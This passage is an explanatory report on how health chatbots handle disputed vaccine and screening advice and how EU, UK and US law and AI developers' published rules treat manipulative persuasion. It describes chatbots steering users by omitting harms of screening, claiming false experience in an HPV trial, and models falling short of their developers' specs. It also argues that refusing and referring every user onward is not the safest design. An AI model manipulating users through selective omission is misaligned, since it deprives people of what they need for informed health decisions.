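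A developer could make its chatbot follow the national authority, follow the weight of evidence, or report the dispute. The table shows how each policy would handle three questions.

| Policy | Does the MMR vaccine cause autism? | How common is overdiagnosis in breast screening? | Should my baby have the rotavirus vaccine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the national authority | Repeats the CDC's doubts | Gives the official estimate | Gives the federal advice, once it has worked out which advice applies |
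| Follow the weight of evidence | Answers no and explains how small any effect must be | Gives the range and the reasons for it | Gives the benefits and harms, but needs a value judgement to recommend anything |
| Report the dispute | Presents two sides | Gives the range | Explains who recommends what, and why |

Following the national authority has advantages. Elected governments are more accountable to the public than AI companies, and national advice can take account of local diseases and services. This is a good reason for a chatbot to give Canadian and American women different information about when their screening programmes start, but whether a vaccine causes autism does not vary by country.

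An official source may contradict itself. When the CDC rewrote its autism page, it kept the old header, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", because of an agreement with the chair of a Senate committee. An asterisk on the header leads to an explanation at the bottom of the page. A chatbot that retrieved only the header would report the opposite of one that retrieved the text below it.

A chatbot that follows the weight of evidence avoids this problem, but somebody must decide which studies count and when a question is settled. Official bodies and scientific opinion can both be wrong for a time. In March 2020, the World Health Organization told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne. A developer that adopts this policy should make its chatbot show the studies behind an answer and update the answer when the evidence changes. The chatbot would still need to report federal decisions accurately,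 because they affect insurance coverage and which vaccines poorer children can get free.

Reporting the dispute works well for recommendations, because a parent can learn that the AAP and the White House disagree and compare their reasons. It is misleading when the dispute is about a settled fact, because two institutions can disagree even when there is no serious scientific doubt. If chatbots reported every such disagreement, a government could create a "dispute" in all their answers by editing a web page.

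A chatbot shouldn't hide the CDC's position from a parent who asks whether the MMR vaccine causes autism, because the parent may see it later and conclude that the chatbot was concealing it. A fair reply might report the disagreement and explain why the evidence favours one side: "No. Large studies have found no higher rate of autism in children who had the MMR vaccine. The CDC's website now says studies haven't ruled out a link. No study can rule out a tiny effect, but these studies show that any effect would have to be very small."

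These policies work best in combination, chosen claim by claim. A chatbot can follow the evidence on factual questions, give the range where estimates differ, and say who made each recommendation.

### How chatbots handle conflicting advice

The best-known recent audit of chatbots' health answers predates the split between the CDC and the AAP. Researchers put 250 questions to five chatbots in February 2025, nine months before the CDC changed its autism page. They judged about half the answers problematic. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*.

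One fault the study found was "hedging language that provided false balance" between scientific and unscientific information, as quoted in eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers in BMJ Open*. A chatbot told to report every dispute could easily repeat this fault. Vaccines may also be a harder subject now than they were during the audit, because official and professional sources no longer agree.

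A chatbot's answer may depend on whether it searches the web. A model trained on text from before November 2025 will probably repeat the CDC's old position from memory, but it may find the new one if it searches. Researchers could test this by asking each question with search on and off, and with and without the words "according to the CDC". They could check whether the chatbot changed its account of the evidence or only its account of what the CDC advises. If mentioning the CDC changed its answer on whether MMR causes autism, the chatbot would be deferring to an authority on a question of fact.

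### Epistemic paternalism

The philosopher Alvin Goldman introduced the term *epistemic paternalism* in 1991 for controlling what information people receive so that they form truer beliefs. One of his examples is a judge who keeps jurors from hearing about a defendant's past crimes because they might give this evidence too much weight. The judge wants the jurors to reach a correct verdict, but doesn't ask them whether they want to hear the evidence.

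Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij developed the idea in *Epistemic Paternalism: A Defence* (2013). On this account, a practice is epistemically paternalistic if it meets three conditions:

- It interferes with people's inquiry, meaning how they find, gather or assess information.
- It does so without consulting them.
- Its purpose is to improve their beliefs or understanding.

A chatbot that explains why MMR does not cause autism, and links to the studies and the CDC's page, hardly interferes with anyone's inquiry, because it only adds something to consider. Bondy's broader description might still apply if the user didn't ask for the correction. A chatbot that refused to discuss the CDC's page, to keep parents from believing it, would clearly be interfering.

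Ahlstrom-Vij thinks such interference can be justified, because people are too confident in their own judgement to protect themselves from error. For instance, clinicians may ignore a statistical model that predicts better than they do. But he says the interference must not conflict with other reasons, such as moral ones, and the evidence must indicate that the people affected will end up better informed. The deployer therefore has to show that its chatbot judges the evidence better than users do, not just that users judge it badly.

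The usual objection is that people who correct others are overconfident too, and may have aims besides the truth. The CDC makes a version of this objection against its own past officials, claiming that health agencies said vaccines do not cause autism in order "to prevent vaccine hesitancy". Even if that was their motive, it would not make the statement false. But people who suspect an institution of choosing facts for their effect have a reason to discount even its true corrections.

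In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Goldman suggests that someone who can't assess the studies can decide whom to trust by looking at the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their past record. Agreement counts for more when the experts reached their views independently. Agreement among separate research teams in several countries that found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism therefore counts for much more than agreement among ten medical societies that repeat one review.

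Some medical bodies are trying to make their advice easier to check. According to IDSA Reporter, former CDC director Rochelle Walensky told a conference that the Vaccine Integrity Project publishes its search methods so that others can examine how it reached its conclusions. Speakers there also acknowledged that professional societies lack the resources to replace a working federal panel. A chatbot can help users compare such sources, but it needs to be reliable itself.

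### How reliable are chatbots as correctors?

An AI that corrects users reliably must also decline to answer when it lacks the knowledge. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model fails to answer correctly, rather than among all its answers.

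Artificial Analysis reports how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than admitting ignorance, on questions it fails to answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If two models each failed to answer 300 of 1,000 questions correctly, the one with a 59% rate would give 177 wrong answers and admit ignorance 123 times, while the one with a 4% rate would give 12 wrong answers.

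A low rate does not make a model the most accurate overall, because a model that knows less has more opportunities to guess. The figures also combine many subjects, so they don't show how often these models are wrong about vaccines or screening. The 2025 audit gives a rough comparison for health. The chatbots declined to answer only two of the 250 questions, even though about half of their answers were problematic. But those models were older, and the researchers designed the questions to push them towards misinformation, as CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* explains.

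A chatbot that looks for false beliefs, like a screening test, raises some false alarms. Suppose 1,000 users each state a belief about a vaccine, and 50 of them are wrong. If the chatbot challenges 90% of the false beliefs and 10% of the true ones, it corrects 45 mistakes but disputes 95 true beliefs. If it challenged only 1% of the true beliefs, it would still correct 45 mistakes but would dispute only nine or ten true beliefs.

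On questions that most users get right, a chatbot should contradict a user only when it has very good grounds. It has them when a user believes that the MMR vaccine causes autism. Its grounds are much weaker when it relies on memory for this month's vaccine schedule, so it should check the schedule or say that its information may be out of date.

### One error, many users

About 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week. If it wrongly corrected one in every thousand of them, it would mislead about 300,000 people a week. A doctor who saw 100 patients a week and made the same mistake at the same rate would mislead about one person every ten weeks.

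Different doctors make different mistakes, so a second opinion can help. If three doctors each had an independent 5% chance of being wrong about a question, the chance that at least two of them were wrong would be about 0.7%. Asking one chatbot three times doesn't give this protection if the chatbot has learned the wrong answer, because it will probably repeat the mistake. Asking chatbots from three companies may help less than it seems to, because their models have learned from much of the same text.

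A slight bias can matter as much as an error. If a chatbot made screening sound a little more attractive than the evidence warrants, and this led one more user in every hundred to be screened, no single user would notice anything wrong, but among ten million users, 100,000 more would be screened.

Scale also makes mistakes easier to correct. A developer can change its chatbot's answer for everyone at once, while a doctor may repeat outdated advice for years. But people who acted on the old answer may not ask again, so a developer that finds a serious error should try to notify the users who received it.

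A chatbot that never corrects anyone and sends every user to a doctor, which a developer might consider the safest policy, would affect as many people as one that corrects them. If a million parents asked whether MMR causes autism and the chatbot declined to answer, those who believed it does would keep believing it, and some of their children might catch measles as a result. Many of the parents could not ask a doctor at that moment, since Axios reports that seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours.

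## What do laws and AI companies' own rules forbid?

Most of the rules that apply to AI would allow a health ministry to set up a chatbot to persuade parents to vaccinate their children. The European Union's ban on manipulative AI would probably allow it even if the chatbot used some manipulative methods, because the ban covers only manipulation that is likely to cause significant harm.

### The European ban

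Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans manipulative and deceptive AI if four conditions hold together, according to the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, which date from February 2025:

1. Someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
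3. These techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The resulting behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The first condition covers both developers and deployers. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

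Subliminal techniques work without people being aware of them. The Commission includes images that flash past too quickly to notice, and misdirection, in which a system draws attention to some content to stop people noticing other content. Purposefully manipulative techniques undermine people's autonomy, often by exploiting biases or emotional weaknesses. People may notice these techniques but be unable to resist them. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The Commission points out that even accurate information can be misleading under EU consumer law, which it uses as a guide. The booking reply in the screening example could count as deceptive because of what it omits.

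The manipulation doesn't have to be intentional, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also notes. A system might learn manipulative techniques from its training data or rewards. A chatbot that stopped mentioning needless treatment because training rewarded bookings could therefore meet the second condition, even if its deployer never decided to hide anything. The Commission is more lenient towards a model that occasionally invents facts if the developer has warned users and added safeguards, but this leniency may not extend to systems meant for health.

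The Commission's view is that people need to know their options, and the risks and benefits of each, to make an informed decision. A regulator would normally ask how a technique is likely to affect an average member of the group it targets, but can consider one person's case if the chatbot tailored its manipulation to them. The regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone's behaviour changed, though an experiment would be good evidence. If 400 of 1,000 users booked after the booking reply, and 300 of 1,000 similar users booked after a version that also mentioned the needless treatments, leaving them out would account for about 100 of the 400 bookings.

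A regulator deciding whether harm is significant would consider how severe it is, how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally don't count as significant.

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits weaknesses due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires material distortion and significant harm, but a regulator does not have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. One of the Commission's examples is a system that targets expensive medical treatments at older people with reduced cognitive capacity. The Commission excludes loneliness because anyone can experience it, and the same reasoning seems to exclude a fear of cancer. If so, a ban on an app that offered a paid scan late at night, when it detected that a user was worrying, would have to rest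 on Article 5(1)(a).

Both bans have applied since February 2025. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no change to the wording of either ban. The European Commission's *AI Act* page still refers companies to the 2025 guidelines, which do not bind the courts. The newest ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, concerns sexual images (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

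Article 50 of the Act also requires developers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The parents in the HPV trial would have learned nothing new from it, because Article 50 has no general requirement to disclose an aim to persuade.

### Why manipulation that improves health can escape

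The Commission wants regulators to interpret the bans narrowly, since they carry the highest fines in the Act. For example, it says the ban doesn't cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people towards healthier choices, such as giving up smoking. Users may suffer some discomfort and stress as they quit, but the Commission considers this temporary and outweighed by the benefit to their health.

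The Commission adds that the chatbot makes no hidden attempt to influence decisions "beyond promoting healthy habits". This reassurance is odd, because a subliminal message is itself a hidden attempt to influence someone. The Commission also doesn't say whether the users wanted to quit. If they did, and had agreed to the technique, few people would object. If they had only asked for help with sleep, the chatbot would be manipulative on most of the philosophers' accounts, but the ban would still not apply.

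The Commission distinguishes lawful persuasion from manipulation. Lawful persuasion can appeal to emotions as well as reason, but the system must be open about its objectives, give relevant and accurate information, and help people evaluate it. The HPV chatbots would not fit this description, since parents read that AI was neutral. The Act did not apply to the trial, which took place outside the EU. Even if it had, a regulator would also have to show that significant harm was likely, and serious reactions to the HPV vaccine are rare.

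A chatbot that misled parents into refusing a measles vaccine would be much more likely to break the ban, because the ban covers harm to other people as well as to the person deceived. The same deceptive technique could therefore be legal when it helps people's health and illegal when it harms it. That makes sense for protecting health, but it gives little protection to someone who objects to being deceived for their own good.

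Screening is a harder case than vaccination. Suppose the booking reply leads a million people who would have declined the test to have it. This prevents 1,000 deaths but causes 100,000 false alarms and 5,000 courses of needless treatment. Some of those treatments might be irreversible surgery, and the Commission treats irreversible harm and large numbers of victims as signs that harm is significant. The deployer would point to the 1,000 deaths prevented. Article 5 has no explicit rule that benefits cancel out harms, but the Commission weighed the two in the smoking example, so the result is hard to predict.

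The Act also exempts lawful medical treatment. For example, a therapist could use subliminal AI techniques to treat a mental illness if the therapist followed medical standards and the patient or their legal representative gave explicit consent. A deployer that kept its aim secret would be unlikely to qualify for this exception.

Consumer law may fill part of the gap. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices whether or not they cause significant harm. A private clinic that sold screening with the booking reply would probably break it, if the omission was likely to change an average customer's decision. In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice held that the directive also covered a public body, a German health insurer that had warned its members they could lose money by leaving. But a ministry that offers a free test is not obviously selling anything,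 so the directive may not cover it.

### What a doctor has to disclose

A doctor who recommends a treatment has a stricter duty. In 1999 Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes, gave birth in a hospital in Lanarkshire, Scotland. Diabetic mothers had a 9% to 10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not mention this, because the chance of serious injury to the baby was very small and many women who heard of the risk would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was left with severe disabilities.

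The UK Supreme Court ruled for Montgomery in 2015, in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*. Doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of any material risks of a recommended treatment, and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material in either of two cases:

- A reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it.
- The doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would be likely to attach significance to it.

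The court refused to reduce this test to a percentage. It allowed doctors to withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm the patient's health, but not to stop the patient from making a choice the doctor thinks is unwise.

The obstetrician's reasoning resembles the reasoning behind the booking reply, which doesn't mention needless treatment because that might put users off screening. A doctor who told a patient only what is in that reply would probably fail the Montgomery test, since many reasonable people would want to know about this harm before agreeing to be screened.

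However, consent law mostly applies after the fact. A patient who sues for negligence has to show that they were injured and would have avoided the injury if the doctor had warned them. The 995 people in 1,000 who escape needless treatment would usually have little to sue over, even though their doctor gave them as little information as the other five received.

Health bodies have no comparable duty when they address the public. They can put up a poster urging people to have a flu jab without listing the side effects, because they have no individual patient in front of them and a nurse can discuss the risks before giving the injection. Similarly, US federal law requires clinicians to hand out an information sheet describing the risks before giving most childhood vaccines, but a campaign that encourages parents to come to the clinic does not have to repeat that information.

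This arrangement works only if the later conversation happens and the person is still open to changing their mind. Someone who does a stool test at home may not speak to a clinician first. Others may have already decided by the time they arrive at an appointment that a chatbot booked for them.

A health chatbot that gives everyone the same general advice, with no information about them, is like an interactive poster. One that reads a user's records, answers questions about their own risk and recommends a test is doing much of what a doctor does before asking for consent. The second part of the Montgomery test suits such a chatbot especially well, because the user may already have told it which risks matter to them, for example by saying last month that they dread unnecessary surgery.

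Courts may still treat the two differently. A clinic owes its patients a duty of care and would struggle to escape that duty by having software talk to them. A company that offers a general chatbot to the public, with a warning that it does not give medical advice, has a better chance of arguing that it did not owe users the same duty. But patients and chatbot users have the same need to know about needless treatment.

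### American consumer law

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

A company that sold the screening test with the percentage reply could well have a legal problem, because many reasonable people misread such figures. A company that used the booking reply would have told a half-truth about the test's harms. The family reply would be much safer legally, because it gives all the counts and the FTC's definition of deception does not cover appeals to guilt.

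The FTC's authority mainly covers businesses. It generally cannot act against a state health department or a genuine charity, which are among the organisations most likely to promote vaccines. States' own consumer laws are also mostly about trade.

Some states have also passed laws on health chatbots. A California law that took effect in 2025 requires clinics to tell patients when AI has written a message about their clinical information, unless a licensed professional has reviewed it. A second California law, from 2026, forbids AI systems to imply that their advice comes from a licensed human professional. The second law would stop a chatbot from calling itself a nurse, but probably not from mentioning the "many parents I've spoken with", as the HPV chatbot did, because that chatbot was claiming experience rather than a licence.

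Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots deals more directly with hidden aims. A mental health chatbot that advertises a product during a conversation must label the advertisement and disclose any sponsorship. A similar rule for screening chatbots would require them to disclose a clinic's payment for each booking, but not a ministry's target for uptake.

### The World Health Organization's guidance and chatbot

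The World Health Organization's (WHO) guidance on health AI is not legally binding. Its *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021) puts protecting human autonomy first among six principles. In 2024 guidance on large AI models, the WHO warned that chatbots might persuade people to act against their own interests or well-being. That warning does not settle what a chatbot may do when its response is meant to serve someone's interests.

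In April 2024 the WHO launched its own health promoter, S.A.R.A.H. (Smart AI Resource Assistant for Health), an animated figure that talked with users in eight languages about subjects such as diet, smoking and stress. At the launch, the WHO acknowledged that AI raises ethical concerns about fair access, privacy, safety and accuracy, data protection, and bias, but it did not mention the risk that encouraging users would become steering them.

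For much of what S.A.R.A.H. covered, this was a small omission, because few well-informed smokers would choose lung disease. But a friendly face and a private conversation can make a public health campaign feel like a consultation, the mismatch Fournier-Tombs and McHardy describe. If a health body used a similar figure to promote a screening test, users might expect the balanced advice they would get from a doctor but hear only the campaign's message. The WHO's principle of autonomy would then require more than accurate advice, because people would need to know the test's harms as well as its benefits to decide for themselves.

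### What AI developers allow

AI developers publish rules for their models that cover some conduct the law does not. OpenAI revised its rules, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how the company reorganised them around five values. One of these, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

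Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a rule that a model can point out consequences a user has overlooked and encourage them to reflect, but should not treat its own prediction of what they would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". A chatbot following this rule could tell a user that having no family history does not mean having no risk, but it could not book a screening appointment on the theory that the user would want one after thinking it over. OpenAI had also revised its rules in August to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

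Some of these rules protect users more firmly than others because they can't be overridden. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* distinguishes a small set of hard rules, which neither developers nor users can override, from a larger set of defaults. (OpenAI uses "developer" for a business that builds a product on its models, which is usually the deployer.) One hard rule forbids using the models for targeted or large-scale manipulation. An instruction to encourage vaccination openly would not breach it. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, an earlier announcement, promised to avoid "steering users with an agenda", but the company has mainly worried about a model pursuing its own agenda, whereas a ministry's vaccination campaign is the deployer's agenda.

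The rules on omissions are less clear. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) told models not to mislead users by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. The booking reply did almost exactly this. But the rule was a default, and deployers could override some defaults. Mowshowitz finds the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged in the new version. A deployer that told a model not to mention needless treatment might therefore argue that its instruction took priority, while a user could reply that the hard limit on manipulation ruled it out.

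Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is stricter about misleading omissions. It forbids Claude from creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. Claude may appeal to emotions only if the appeal is accurate and relevant, and may not exploit psychological weaknesses. Under the constitution's test, something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone.

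Deployers can restrict what Claude discusses and give it a purpose, but they cannot make it work against the interests of its users. Claude could therefore follow an instruction to promote vaccination, and probably one to recommend screening, but it could not use the booking reply to make the test seem safer than it is.

Even this case is open to some dispute, because the constitution lets Claude withhold information for a deployer's legitimate business reasons, and a clinic might say that it wants short replies. The chatbot could follow such an instruction honestly by telling users that it can't discuss the test's harms and that they should ask a clinician about them, so that they know something is missing. Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgement in such cases. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action.

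Since September 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has included harmful manipulation among the dangerous capabilities the company monitors. This means a model so manipulative that people could misuse it to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and cause severe harm on a large scale. The company tests its models for this capability and considers extra safeguards if one reaches the threshold. The framework does not cover how a model should answer one person's question about a test, so it gives no reason to refuse an instruction to promote vaccination and no protection against the booking reply.

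So OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules would permit a deployer to instruct a model to promote vaccination, and Google DeepMind's framework would not prevent it. In the HPV trial, OpenAI's GPT-4o followed such an instruction.

Models also break their developers' rules. According to Cornelißen's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 of the developers' published rules. It used the developers' own models as judges, which should have favoured the models tested, yet found compliance gaps of up to 20%. Newer models may do better, but a deployer can't assume that a chatbot will mention needless treatment just because its developer has published a rule about honesty.

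### The four replies under these rules

In the table's hypothetical case, a private clinic runs the chatbot and charges for the test. As before, the clinic chose the counts reply to inform users and the other three replies to get bookings.

| Rule | Counts reply | Percentage reply | Family reply | Booking reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU manipulation ban | Allowed | Banned only if significant harm is likely | Probably allowed | Banned only if significant harm is likely |
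| EU consumer law | Allowed | Probably misleading | Allowed, unless the pressure is excessive | Probably misleading |
| UK consent law, if a doctor gave only this information | Probably enough | Not enough | Probably enough | Not enough |
| US deception law | Allowed | Probably deceptive | Probably allowed | Probably deceptive |
| WHO guidance (not binding) | Fits | Conflicts with autonomy | Unclear | Conflicts with autonomy |
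| OpenAI's Model Spec | Allowed | Against a default | Unclear | Against a default |
| Anthropic's constitution | Allowed | Forbidden | Depends on whether the appeal is accurate and relevant | Forbidden |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

If a ministry ran the same chatbot and offered the test free, the consumer laws in the table might no longer apply. The EU ban would still apply, as would consent law at any later appointment. Which developer's rules applied would depend on whose model the ministry had chosen.

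Almost all of the rules in the table allow the family reply, because most of them deal with missing or misleading information and the reply gives the user all the figures. None clearly requires the clinic to disclose that it wants bookings. If the clinic gave users the full counts but chose the wording that got the most bookings, it would run little risk of action by a regulator.

Repetition is mostly unregulated too. EU consumer law bans persistent and unwanted sales messages, but a free public service could keep bringing up a test the user has already declined.

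The largest gap concerns which mistakes a chatbot corrects. A deployer that wants bookings could have its chatbot correct only the mistakes that keep people from being screened. Every correction could meet the standard of the counts reply, so a regulator reading any single conversation might find no misleading statement. Someone would have to compare thousands of conversations to detect the bias, and none of these rules specifically requires a deployer to do that.
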